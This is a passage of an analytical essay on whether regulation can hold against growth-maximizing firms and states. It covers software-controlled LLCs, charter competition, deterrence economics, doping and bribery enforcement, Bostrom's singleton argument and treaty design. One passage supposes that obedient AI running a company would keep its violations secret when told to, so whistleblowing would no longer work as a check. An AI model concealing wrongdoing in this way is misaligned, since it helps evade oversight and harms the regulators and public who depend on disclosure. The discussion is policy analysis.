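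The argument starts from a method devised by another law professor, Shawn Bayern. A founder sets up two limited liability companies whose operating agreements hand all decisions to software. The founder then makes each company a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, as the law may require, but no person is left in charge. The software can now own property, sign contracts and hire people through the companies.

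A state could ban such arrangements, but the founder could form the companies in another state. Existing companies could also leave, in four ways that LoPucki lists. A company can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere, merge into one, or convert directly into a company of the new jurisdiction. Delaware and Nevada also let a foreign company register there while keeping its original registration, so it already has a second legal home if the first adopts hostile laws. LoPucki examined eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that all but China and Japan had at least one route in and out.

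States that profit from charters have little reason to help with a ban. Delaware got more than a quarter of its revenue from the charter business in the mid-2000s. LoPucki concludes that when companies can choose their regulators and want no regulation, the race will be "to no meaningful regulation at all", and that a ban could work only once nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it.

LoPucki thinks that to prevent or control such companies, governments would need to regulate the most capable AI directly, prohibit software from controlling companies, make every company disclose the people who ultimately own and control it, and trace money across borders in real time.

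### Could a government still forbid them?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that Bayern's method wouldn't work because courts would not let a company continue after its last member had left. Bayern replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that using two companies that own each other avoids this problem, and that other arrangements come close to the same result. For example, a founder could appoint 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. People would formally own the company but could never take control of it.

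Bayern agrees with LoPucki that a single willing state would be enough, since other states would almost certainly recognize the companies it created. But Bayern sets aside how dangerous those companies would be, and notes that legislatures could repeal the statutes that allow them. LoPucki answers that a state that repealed its statute would lose business to other states and achieve little.

LoPucki's argument is weaker when applied to rules on what a company does. Bayern notes that a company run by software is still subject to outside regulation, and a state can ask a court to dissolve it. LoPucki accepts that governments can seize assets within their territory and require companies to obey their rules to do business there, but notes that they have rarely used these powers to regulate companies formed elsewhere. LoPucki also assumes, without arguing for it, that governments will fail to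 regulate the software directly. If they could require safety features in any AI that runs on computers in their territory, where the company is registered would matter much less. The software might then move to servers abroad, but the company's customers, warehouses and bank accounts would be harder to move.

Fines could also work. A program built to maximize growth has a strong reason to avoid losing its assets, so a large enough penalty should affect its choices even though, as LoPucki stresses, software cannot go to prison.

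Some legislatures have already acted, but often against the wrong target. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* also counts North Dakota and Tennessee. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, reads North Dakota's law differently, because legislators removed the prohibition before passing the bill. Liebman also notes that the Idaho and Utah laws leave corporate personhood intact. Bayern's method needs only corporate personhood, since the company is the legal person and the software makes its decisions. A bill in the Ohio Legislature comes closer to the problem because, as introduced, it would bar AI from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. If Ohio passed it, a founder could still try forming the company in another state and doing business in Ohio, and courts would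 have to decide whether the ban applied.

Delaware may do the opposite. In July 2026 it proposed a new kind of company, the AIC, which an AI agent would run. Within a supervised trial, the company could sign contracts, own property and face lawsuits (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). One human would still have to take part (Cawley, 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). On October 26, James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*). The plan was still a proposal in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

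These events fit LoPucki's theory fairly well. None of the states that AI Frontiers lists is a leading seller of charters, so a ban costs them little, while Delaware, the leading seller, is designing a product for AI. Bayern noted on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that Vermont had already authorized companies whose governance runs partly or wholly on blockchain software. But Delaware's plan includes supervision and a human, so it is far from having no meaningful regulation. Comer's letter is also a reminder that Congress could set a rule for all fifty states, although founders could still incorporate abroad.

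### Do jurisdictions really race to the bottom?

The best general evidence comes from Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, which surveys research on labor rules, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. A regulatory race requires firms to move across borders because the costs and benefits of regulation differ, and governments to shape their rules to affect those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux find that both conditions hold "only in rare circumstances".

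Many familiar examples meet only the first condition. Houston and colleagues, for instance, found that bank lending shifted to other countries, but their finding doesn't show that those countries had loosened their rules to attract it.

The recent contest over charters appears to meet both conditions. Companies left Delaware, Texas and Nevada rewrote their laws to attract them, and Delaware's legislators had fees and departures in mind when they responded. Each state moved toward giving directors and controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. People disagree about whether this lowered standards. Small shareholders have fewer grounds to sue, but supporters of the Delaware law think it restored predictability after judges had made the rules uncertain. As a safeguard, Delaware still requires a controlling shareholder who wants the law's protection to have somebody disinterested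 approve the deal.

Magnuson (2025) argues in *The Race to the Middle* that such contests may stop before the bottom. States learn from laws that others have already tested, and companies ask for rules they know. Rules similar to other states' are also more useful to firms that operate across state lines. And a state that stays close to the mainstream is less likely to provoke Congress. On this account, states tend to end up with mediocre but satisfactory rules.

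For a human-centered owner this is only partly good news, because a moderate common rule leaves it paying alone for any stricter review.

### Why most firms stay

Only 33 companies left Delaware in two and a half years, compared with the 3,579 listed companies of that size that have headquarters in the United States. Delaware's share of new listings rose from 77 percent of companies in 2025 to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Its share by market value was only 7 percent, almost entirely because SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, chose Texas.

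Giblin notes that Delaware still offers a large body of precedent and specialist courts. A company's lawyers can predict fairly well how a Delaware judge will treat a merger, and a looser statute that no court has interpreted may be worth less to the company. Investors don't seem to see much gain in leaving either. Reincorporation Tracker's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* covers 47 firms and finds no systematic effect on share prices. On the day a firm disclosed the vote result, its shares rose by an average of 0.16 percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

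Shareholders can also refuse a change of legal home. In June 2026 Archer Aviation asked its shareholders to approve moving its legal home to Texas and got 31 percent of the vote. Several other proposals passed narrowly.

Firms may therefore stay under strict rules without caring about the values behind them. Shipowners spend less time with inspectors if their ships are registered under a well-regarded flag, and a company with a Delaware charter has less to explain to investors. Legislators can encourage firms to accept a strict rule by attaching benefits to it, such as faster inspections, reliable courts or easier access to customers.

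But the firms that stay may differ from those that leave. In six of the twelve companies that left Delaware in the first half of 2026, one shareholder had more than a third of the votes, the level at which the new Delaware law treats a shareholder as in control. Nolledo and colleagues found that 55 percent of the proposals to change states in the 2025 voting season involved companies with a controlling or significant shareholder. The figure fell to 29 percent later that year, however, according to *The State of US Reincorporations* from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

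A growth maximizer could well be a company whose one founder can decide to move its legal home without persuading anyone else. The fastest-growing competitor matters most in the long run, so a low rate of departure is less reassuring to a human-centered owner than to a regulator who cares about the average firm.

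## How much do weak enforcement and political pressure give back?

A growth maximizer that doesn't move its factories or legal home can still break the rule and hope to avoid punishment. It can also spend money to have the rule repealed, delayed or left unenforced. Either way, it regains some of the growth it would have lost under the rule.

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. A person commits an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and resources. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives, because they may simply face different costs and benefits. For a firm that cares only about money, the theory gives a simple condition. The firm complies only if:

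probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > what the firm saves by violating

Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by skipping human review, and the regulator catches one violator in twenty each year. A fine will deter the firm only if it exceeds $200 million. If the law allows at most $50 million, the firm expects to pay $2.5 million a year in fines, so it expects to gain $7.5 million a year by breaking the rule. A human-centered owner would pay for the review whether or not anyone enforced the law, and so would give up the $10 million saving.

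A government can raise either the probability or the size of the penalty. Raising the fine seems cheaper, because it only requires changing the law, whereas catching more violators takes inspectors. But Becker notes that people with experience of the courts commonly believe the chance of conviction affects the number of offenses more than the severity of the punishment does.

An owner who maximizes long-run growth might be an exception, because a rare but ruinous loss would slow growth more than frequent small losses with the same average. But a fine can't take more than the violator has.

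### Violators who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studies people and firms that cannot fully pay what a court says they owe. If the firm in the example has only $50 million, a fine of $200 million or even $1 billion costs it at most $50 million. The regulator could deter it only by catching more than one violator in five.

The problem is worse when the harm is large. Shavell (2005) explains that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause will engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year, but the company expects to lose only $500,000, because it can't lose more than it has. The company would therefore lose money by spending $5 million a year to remove the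 danger, even though doing so would prevent ten times as much expected damage.

A rich growth maximizer can put itself in the same position by giving the risky work to a subsidiary that owns very little. If the subsidiary holds 5 percent of the group's resources and courts treat it as a separate company, even a fine that bankrupts the subsidiary costs the group only 5 percent. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught each year, the expected loss is about half a percentage point of annual growth, which may be much less than the cost of complying.

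Governments could require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets, or to buy liability insurance, before they do anything dangerous. An asset minimum would shut out small firms that are careful but poor, and some of these may have human-centered owners. Insurance is easier on small firms, and insurers have their own reason to check how carefully their customers work. But insurers can go bankrupt too, and a serious enough AI accident could cost more than any of them could pay.

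### When a weak rule is worse than none

An honest firm may have to document its conduct for the regulator even if it already behaved well. If this paperwork lowers its growth by 0.3 percentage points a year, and expected fines lower a violator's growth by only 0.1 points, the honest firm falls behind 0.2 points a year faster than it would with no rule.

A weak rule also handicaps firms that do not share the value behind it but obey the law from habit or to protect their reputation. Without the rule, these firms would have copied the growth maximizer's methods. As more firms obey, a violator can gain more. If all ten bidders for a contract offer bribes, each bribe may achieve little, but if only one does, that bidder has a very good chance of winning.

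It is hard to tell how often this happens, because successful violators don't appear in official records. Researchers have tried to count them in elite sport and international business.

### How many elite athletes dope?

Anti-doping laboratories reported on 288,865 samples from athletes in 2023, and 0.80 percent showed evidence of a banned substance or method, according to AthleticsAfrica's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees the testing.

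Surveys suggest that far more athletes dope. For *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,167 athletes at two events in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. Each athlete thought of someone whose date of birth they knew. If the date fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether that person was born between January and June. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they themselves had knowingly doped in the past year. Nobody else could tell which question an athlete had answered, so a "yes" did not reveal that the athlete had doped.

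The researchers could still estimate how many athletes had doped. Out of every 100 athletes, about 33 would get the harmless question, and about 17 of those would answer yes. If 46 of the 100 answer yes, the other 29 yes answers must come from the 67 or so athletes who got the doping question, so about 43 percent of that group admitted doping. The actual estimates were 43.6 percent at the World Championships and 57.1 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. Only 0.5 percent and 3.6 percent of the drug tests at those events were positive, according to the University of Tübingen.

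These figures don't directly give an athlete's chance of getting caught. The survey answers cover a whole year, while a test finds only what is detectable that day, and authorities may test the same athlete many times.

The survey estimates may also be too high. In *Hidden figures*, Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022) report another survey at the same two events. Athletes saw five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and said only how many were true. This method gave much lower estimates of 21.2 percent at the World Championships and 10.6 percent at the Pan-Arab Games. Most comparable studies of elite athletes have also produced estimates below 25 percent.

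Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) reply in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* that the counting method also gave a figure of only 8.6 percent for athletes at the Pan-Arab Games who took vitamins or other supplements, whereas earlier research puts it at around 70 percent. Athletes had to keep the count in their heads, so some may have missed a true statement. When Ulrich and colleagues allowed for this, the same answers implied that at least 36.7 percent of athletes at the World Championships and at least 39.9 percent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped. They now describe their 2018 results as at least 30 and 45 percent.

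The supplement figure seriously weakens the lower estimates, since a method that misses most users of a legal product probably misses many dopers too. But nobody has checked either method against the true rate. Between a fifth and a half of the athletes at the 2011 World Championships seem to have doped within the year. Even the lowest estimate for the Pan-Arab Games is about three times the rate of positive tests there.

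Enforcement also burdens clean athletes. According to *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing*, American athletes in the highest-risk group have to name an hour for every day of the year when testers can find them. Clean athletes give up some privacy this way and may still lose to a doper the tests miss.

### A competition without the ban

The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on May 24, 2026, let athletes take drugs that other competitions ban. Organizers offered $250,000 for winning an event and a $1 million bonus for beating a world record. They reported that 38 of the 42 athletes had doped under medical supervision over eight weeks (Muller, 2026, *Enhanced Games*).

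Three athletes who said they were clean won events at the Enhanced Games, although by the organizers' count only four of the 42 competitors had not doped. Fred Kerley won the men's 100 meters, Tristan Evelyn won the women's, and Hunter Armstrong won the men's 50-meter backstroke. If doping gives a large advantage, clean athletes should have done badly. Athletes set 13 personal bests, Front Office Sports (2026) reports, but only one athlete beat a world record in the 22 events. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds under the record, in a suit that ordinary competitions also ban. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) points out that he had already swum a comparable time in a demonstration the year before.

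The results are weak evidence about how much doping helps. The fields were small, and Kerley was a former world champion whose winning time of 9.97 seconds was much slower than his best. Eight weeks of drugs may also do less than years of them. Measuring the advantage would require comparing similar athletes with and without the drugs. Still, the results suggest that a growth maximizer's freedom to use any method won't always outweigh an opponent's greater ability.

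The Games also gave athletes a way to avoid the ordinary rules, much as Texas and Nevada did for companies. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid* (Stewart, 2026), Armstrong said that eight members of the US national swimming team had asked how to enter the next Games. Armstrong competed clean, so money may attract them more than drugs do. If so, ordinary competitions could keep more athletes by paying them better. A league that relies on its members' goodwill to enforce a burdensome rule is vulnerable to a rival that offers larger prizes.

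### Banning foreign bribery

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which made it a crime for American firms to bribe foreign officials. Their foreign competitors could still pay bribes. Until the late 1990s, many countries even let firms deduct such bribes from their taxes, according to *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, a study of the convention's effects on trade.

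American firms complained that they were losing business, and in 1988 Congress told the government to negotiate similar laws with other countries. Those negotiations led to the 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, which requires members to punish their own firms for bribes paid abroad. Like the 26 pottery firms that went to Parliament, the American firms had asked their government to make their competitors bear the same cost.

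Every member made the same promise, but they have enforced it very unevenly. OECD (2022) data cover criminal cases from 1999 to the end of 2021:

| Country | Share of world exports | Companies punished for foreign bribery | Individuals punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.0% | 155 | 122 |
| Germany | 7.3% | 12 | 354 |
| Japan | 3.3% | 2 | 13 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 16 | 25 |
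| Switzerland | 2.1% | 12 | 14 |
| Russia | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |
| All 44 members | 64.0% | 264 | 687 |

The United States punished 59 percent of the companies, though it had 9 percent of world exports. Germany's large figure for individuals includes some who paid to end a case and some punished for related offenses, so it is hard to compare with the others. By the end of 2024, 16 of the 46 members had not reported any penalty for foreign bribery, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the world's largest economies are combatting* (2026).

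Governments have a reason to join the convention and then do little to enforce it. A state's exporters may lose contracts if it prosecutes them, so the state does best if others enforce the rule while it only appears to. Becker's condition applies to states too, and the convention penalizes them only mildly. Members inspect one another and publish the results, and no country can block a report about itself.

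Publicity seems to have helped. The inspections began to focus on actual enforcement in 2010. Members brought 259 bribery cases in the five years before that and 641 in the five years after (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026, *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*). The timing fits the stricter inspections, though other pressures to prosecute may have grown then too.

### Bribery by firms outside the convention

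The convention leaves out exporters such as China and India. In *"Leakage" in international regulatory regimes*, Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) argue that it may have led firms from countries outside it to bribe more. If firms bound by the convention stop bribing officials for a permit, or stop competing for it, an outside firm's bribe is more likely to win the permit, so more outside firms find a bribe worth its cost and risk.

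The theory grew out of a puzzle in Vietnam. Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, surveyed foreign firms there about bribery using a method that hid each firm's answer. After 2010, firms from member countries bribed less relative to outside firms. But according to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, outside firms also bribed more than before, by enough to cancel out the improvement. Chapman and colleagues add that firms from member countries became more likely to route bribes through local subcontractors, so part of their apparent improvement was creative compliance or concealment.

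Crippa and colleagues tested the idea worldwide, using 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. They counted only the 658 cases that first came to light outside the bribing firm's home country, because a country with energetic prosecutors would expose more of its own firms and look more corrupt in a simple count. They compared firms from countries that had entered the stricter stage of inspection with firms from countries that had not.

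Where the two groups rarely competed, bribery by bound firms fell by about its entire earlier average, which, taken literally, would mean that it almost stopped. Where competition was most intense, firms from the other countries added nearly two cases of bribery for every one that bound firms gave up. At that extreme, the rule took business from honest firms and increased total bribery.

The study can count only discovered bribes, and few markets are at the extreme where the increase outweighed the decrease. The comparison group also includes some convention members that had not yet reached the stricter stage. But the pattern matches both the theory and the earlier results from Vietnam.

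Whether bound firms lost much overall is less clear. Chapman and colleagues found that firms from countries that enforced the convention accounted for a shrinking share of new foreign investment in Vietnam. But Crippa (2023), which covers a wider set of countries, concludes that anti-bribery rules shared through international organizations do not necessarily harm regulated firms in the competition for investment. A firm that stops bribing may lose some contracts but do well where officials don't expect bribes.

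### The American pause

In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 law until the government had written new guidelines. The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping* quotes him as saying that the law "sounds good on paper but in practicality, it's a disaster". The campaign group Transparency International argues that the United States first froze and then weakened enforcement, and that this signals that bribery is acceptable.

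Before 1988, American firms had complained that the law held them back while foreign competitors took the business, and much the same complaint lay behind the pause. The United States responded the first time by binding those competitors too, but this time it loosened the rule at home. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 French government report that made the opposite accusation, that the United States used the law as a weapon of economic warfare, mainly against European companies. Each government believed the law favored the other's firms, which makes a common rule hard to sustain.

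A pause in enforcement leaves the law in place, so a later administration could prosecute bribes paid during the pause. Other countries can also prosecute some of the same firms. A careful American company therefore still has reasons not to bribe. But a growth maximizer that expects the politics to stay favorable faces a much lower expected penalty, and companies that spent heavily on compliance can't get the money back.

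The pause also matters outside the United States, because American prosecutors have punished many foreign companies. Of the cases that Crippa and colleagues collected, 231 first came to light through American action against firms based elsewhere. When one member does much of the enforcing, a policy change there can weaken the rule for everyone. Even before the pause, Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers.

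### Growth can weaken a rule

A fine fixed in dollars may stop deterring a firm as it grows, because a firm that doubles in size may save twice as much by skipping review. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, like the GDPR's, avoids this problem.

Delay also makes fines lighter. Suppose a court would fine a firm $100 million, but appeals postpone payment for five years. If the firm grows 10 percent a year, the fine is then only 62 percent as large relative to the firm's resources. A rich violator can pay lawyers to keep a case going that long, while a public agency may have to settle so its staff can work on other cases.

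Larger firms also have more reason to fight the rule itself. Suppose a rule costs firms 2.5 percent of their resources each year, and a $100 million campaign of lobbying and lawsuits would delay it by two years. The delay would save a firm with $1 billion about $50 million, so the campaign wouldn't be worth the money. It would save a firm with $10 billion about $500 million, so the campaign would be well worth paying for. The break-even point is $2 billion, which the smaller firm would reach in about seven years if it grew at 10 percent a year.

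A human-centered owner can pay for lobbyists too, but if both owners spend the same fraction of their resources on politics, the gap between their political budgets grows as fast as the gap between their resources, in the maximizer's favor. A rule that narrows the difference in growth slows this, so early enforcement also protects the rule's political support later.

Anyone measuring political pressure over AI has to count the money on both sides, because opponents of a rule may face organized supporters, as the pork industry did in Congress. If opponents spent $100 million on an election and supporters spent $60 million, quoting only the larger figure would exaggerate the pressure on legislators. The supporters' money may not all come from human-centered owners, since a growth maximizer may back a rule that hurts its competitors more than itself. The side that spends more can still lose,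 especially when voters care about the issue.

### Raising the chance of getting caught

Since firms can shield their assets and delay their fines, a regulator often has more to gain from catching more violators. Audits are the most direct way to do this, and they work better when auditors don't depend on the firm for future business and choose their targets by risk. American anti-doping officials test athletes most often in sports they consider high-risk, and *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found about as much doping in those sports as in others. The extra testing may have prevented some doping, but officials may also have misjudged which sports were risky. The study also relied on athletes' own admissions.

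Insiders often know things that an auditor would miss. If each employee who knows about a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent with five such employees and about 64 percent with fifty. A reward paid out of the fine could make each person more willing to report, though it may also attract false reports. The International Testing Agency, which manages anti-doping programs for many sports, says that tips through its confidential platform rose by 68 percent in 2024.

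AI could make this method much weaker. If obedient AI does most of a company's work, few people there could report anything, and the AI would presumably keep the company's secrets if told to. Governments might then need their own people inside the company, such as embedded evaluators.

Personal liability helps with violators who can't pay. A fine won't deter a bankrupt subsidiary, but the executive who ran it can still go to prison or lose the right to manage a company. Personal liability also helps with large firms that may treat fines as a business expense, because their managers may be unwilling to go to prison for the shareholders. But convention members have been punishing fewer individuals for foreign bribery, from about 30 a year in criminal cases between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024.

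Competitors can also expose violations. A company that loses a contract to a briber knows the market and has a strong reason to complain, and a human-centered owner that reports a rival's violation raises that rival's expected penalty. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so somebody independent has to check them. Reporting works best when a violation leaves traces that outsiders can find, as illegal production of the ozone-destroying gas CFC-11 did in the atmosphere. A competitor may notice a suspiciously low bid, but would have much more trouble noticing that nobody had read an AI's decisions before they took effect.

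## Can rival states be bound, and what if one stays out?

A government can fine or imprison people who break its laws, but no higher authority can do this to a government that refuses to sign a treaty. A treaty therefore binds only the states that want it and those that others can persuade, pay or force to join. The growth maximizer may also be a country, with its own army and courts.

### Competition between powers

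In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argues that a state can't protect uncompetitive ways of life for long while it has rivals. He imagines a future in which people can copy their minds onto computers, where the copies reproduce almost instantly. In one scenario, the copies hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized software because it is more efficient, until no conscious beings are left. In another, they stay conscious but do nothing except dull work. In both scenarios, they outcompete *eudaemonic agents*, Bostrom's term for those that stay conscious and keep interests such as friendship, art and play.

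Eudaemonic agents are in much the same position as human-centered owners, and Bostrom sees only two ways to save them. One is to stop single-minded competitors from ever arising. Error-free copying would not be enough, because some people alive today would already give up their leisure to get ahead, and others might change as they learned or enhanced themselves. Reliably preventing such competitors might require a society that bans experiments and never changes, which Bostrom considers undesirable in itself.

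The other way is to change which kinds of agent prosper. Laws and institutions partly determine this, so a society could arrange them, for example through taxes and subsidies, to favor the eudaemonic kind. A single state could do this at home, but if the policy made it less productive than its rivals, Bostrom writes, "evolutionary selection would simply reemerge at a higher level". States that cared only about their competitive position would outgrow those that protected other things, which in the long run would become marginal, disappear or give up their policies.

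A government that expects to fall behind might also drop a policy that puts it at a disadvantage before any rival has overtaken it. Competition can therefore end such policies long before governments have to drop them to keep up.

The British ban on sow stalls is a small example of selection moving from competition between farmers to competition between countries. The ban stopped British pig farmers from using the stalls to undercut one another, but foreign farmers then took much of their market. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to policies that make a country more productive, such as a safety law that prevents expensive accidents, because these carry no values tax.

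### What counts as a singleton?

Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control such competition. A singleton is a world order with one highest level of decision-making and no outside competitor. Bostrom (2005) adds in *What is a Singleton?* that it must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, including taxation. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

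A singleton could be a world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI, or a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a moral code could qualify if it enforced itself. Suppose the code requires its followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders gain by adopting it, so it could spread to everyone without a central government.

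This definition is so broad that the conclusion is nearly true by definition. If several powers found a lasting way to stop competition from wearing away their values, Bostrom could call the arrangement a singleton. The argument is still useful because it implies that the arrangement has to last and has to include every power that could outgrow its members.

A treaty can be worth having even if it covers only one practice. An agreement to stop making a certain chemical, for example, can end competition over that chemical without giving anyone control over taxes or territory.

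Bostrom is also wary of singletons. If one of many states becomes oppressive or stagnates, people can leave it, and better-run states can overtake it or serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have no other states around it, and it might last forever. Bostrom thinks Earth will more likely than not end up with a singleton eventually, but leaves open whether anyone should work toward one now.

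### The arithmetic of one outsider

Bostrom observes that the "long run" could be quite short if competitors can reproduce rapidly. The share equation lets us calculate how short.

Suppose a treaty takes *c* off every member's annual growth rate. One outsider, with a share *e* of the world's resources, ignores the treaty and would otherwise grow at the same rate as the members. The ratio of the outsider's resources to the members' starts at *e*/(1 − *e*) and grows at the rate *c*. The outsider holds half of everything when that ratio reaches one, which takes:

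years to reach half = ln((1 − *e*)/*e*) / *c*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For an outsider that starts with 1 percent, ln(99) is about 4.6. It needs about 230 years with an advantage of 2 percentage points a year, and about 23 years with an advantage of 20 points.

A growth advantage of 20 percentage points is hard to imagine in today's economy, but the same restraint could produce one if AI made growth much faster. If review and leisure reduce a country's growth by a fifth, it loses 2 points when it could grow at 10 percent a year and 20 points when it could grow at 100 percent.

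| Outsider's starting share | Years to reach half, 2-point advantage | Years to reach half, 20-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 345 | 35 |
| 1% | 230 | 23 |
| 10% | 110 | 11 |
| 30% | 42 | 4 |

Treaty members should worry more about how fast an outsider can grow than about its starting size. At a 2-point growth advantage, halving the outsider's initial share from 1 percent to 0.5 percent adds only about 35 years to the time it takes to reach half the total, while halving the advantage adds 230.

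The growth is also easy to overlook at first. An outsider with 1 percent and a 2-point advantage takes 120 years to reach 10 percent. Members could pressure it most easily during that time, but they would also have the least reason to do so.

The formula assumes that members keep trading with the outsider as before. If they stop, its advantage may shrink. Suppose trade with members contributes 1.5 points a year to the outsider's growth. Without this trade its advantage falls from 2 points to 0.5, and it needs about 920 years to reach half. If the trade contributed more than 2 points, the outsider would lose share instead. (Members lose something from the break too, which would make the outsider's position slightly better than this.)

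It also assumes that nobody catches up, so the advantage stays the same forever. Poor countries sometimes grow quickly by copying technology from richer ones, then slow down once they have copied most of it. An outsider that starts with 1 percent and has a 20-point advantage for ten years, then none, levels off at about 7 percent. Members may also learn from an outsider's inventions without adopting the methods the treaty bans.

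Finally, it assumes that nobody uses force. Members with 99 percent of the world's resources could probably compel an outsider with 1 percent to join, though a human-centered state might object to that. The outsider might later be able to compel them. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could permanently stop their faster-growing competitors from taking their property.

A country can get richer even as its share of total resources falls. Bostrom calls a falling share a disaster even if the losers keep everything they own, because the winners take unclaimed resources, such as those in space. But he also notes that such competitors could be useful on balance if they increased the total available. An outsider that sold cheap medicines to treaty members might improve their lives even as its own share grew relative to theirs.

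### Treaties that enforce themselves

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studies treaties that no higher authority can enforce. He treats such a treaty as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and each can cut its pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. No country will cut pollution alone, since it would pay 3.5 to gain 1. If all 100 made the cut, each would pay 3.5 and gain 100, for a net gain of 96.5.

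A treaty with three members isn't worth having, because each would give up 3.5 for a benefit of 3. With four members, each gives up 3.5 for a benefit of 4, a net gain of 0.5. If one of the four leaves, the other three have no reason to continue and the one that left loses its 0.5, so none of them leaves. But a fifth country would net only 1.5 by joining, compared with 4 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at four members out of 100.

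More countries would join if the cuts cost more. If a cut cost 95.5, a treaty would need 96 members before it was worth having, and those members would stay. But then even full cooperation would gain each country only 4.5. Barrett concludes more generally that a self-enforcing treaty tends to have many members only when there is little to gain from cooperation.

The countries in Barrett's model all want cleaner air. A state that cares only about growth has even less reason to join an agreement than they do, because other countries' human review or leisure would benefit it only by making them easier to overtake.

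In later work, including *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett examines how trade restrictions can change this. Suppose that joining a treaty lowers a state's growth by 2 points a year, and that members trade only with one another, so outsiders can trade only among themselves. Suppose too that access to all the world's markets adds 4 points to a state's growth, and access to some of them adds roughly a proportional share. If members make up three quarters of the world economy, the state gains about 1 point whether it joins (3 from trade, minus 2) or stays out. It will therefore join if the members' share is larger than that, and otherwise stay out. Two outcomes are stable, one where nearly everyone joins and one where nearly nobody does.

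Governments can move from one to the other by agreeing that a treaty takes effect only once enough of them ratify it. Early members then don't have to restrain themselves while most of their competitors remain outside. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code would spread in much the same way, because its followers also reserve benefits for one another.

Members must also be willing to carry out their threat, since they lose customers and supplies under a trade ban. They are most likely to do so when free trade would hurt them more than the ban, for example because factories would move to the outsider.

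### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol has most of these features. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986.

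Article 4 required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the start date. Later provisions also restricted exports of the chemicals and imports of products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the same limits as members.

To encourage developing countries to join, members also gave them extra time to comply, and from the early 1990s a fund financed by richer members covered much of their cost of switching to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

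It is hard to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. The treaty had other advantages too: ozone loss threatened people everywhere with skin cancer, a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes turned out to be affordable. American officials estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if it acted alone. The Protocol is therefore good evidence that trade restrictions and payments can bring the remaining states into a treaty that most already want, but weaker evidence about states that would only lose from the rule.

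Joining the Protocol also didn't guarantee compliance. It required countries to stop making CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam, by 2010, with minor exceptions. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that world emissions of the gas had risen by about a quarter after 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the rise to eastern China, where emissions had increased by about 7,000 tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

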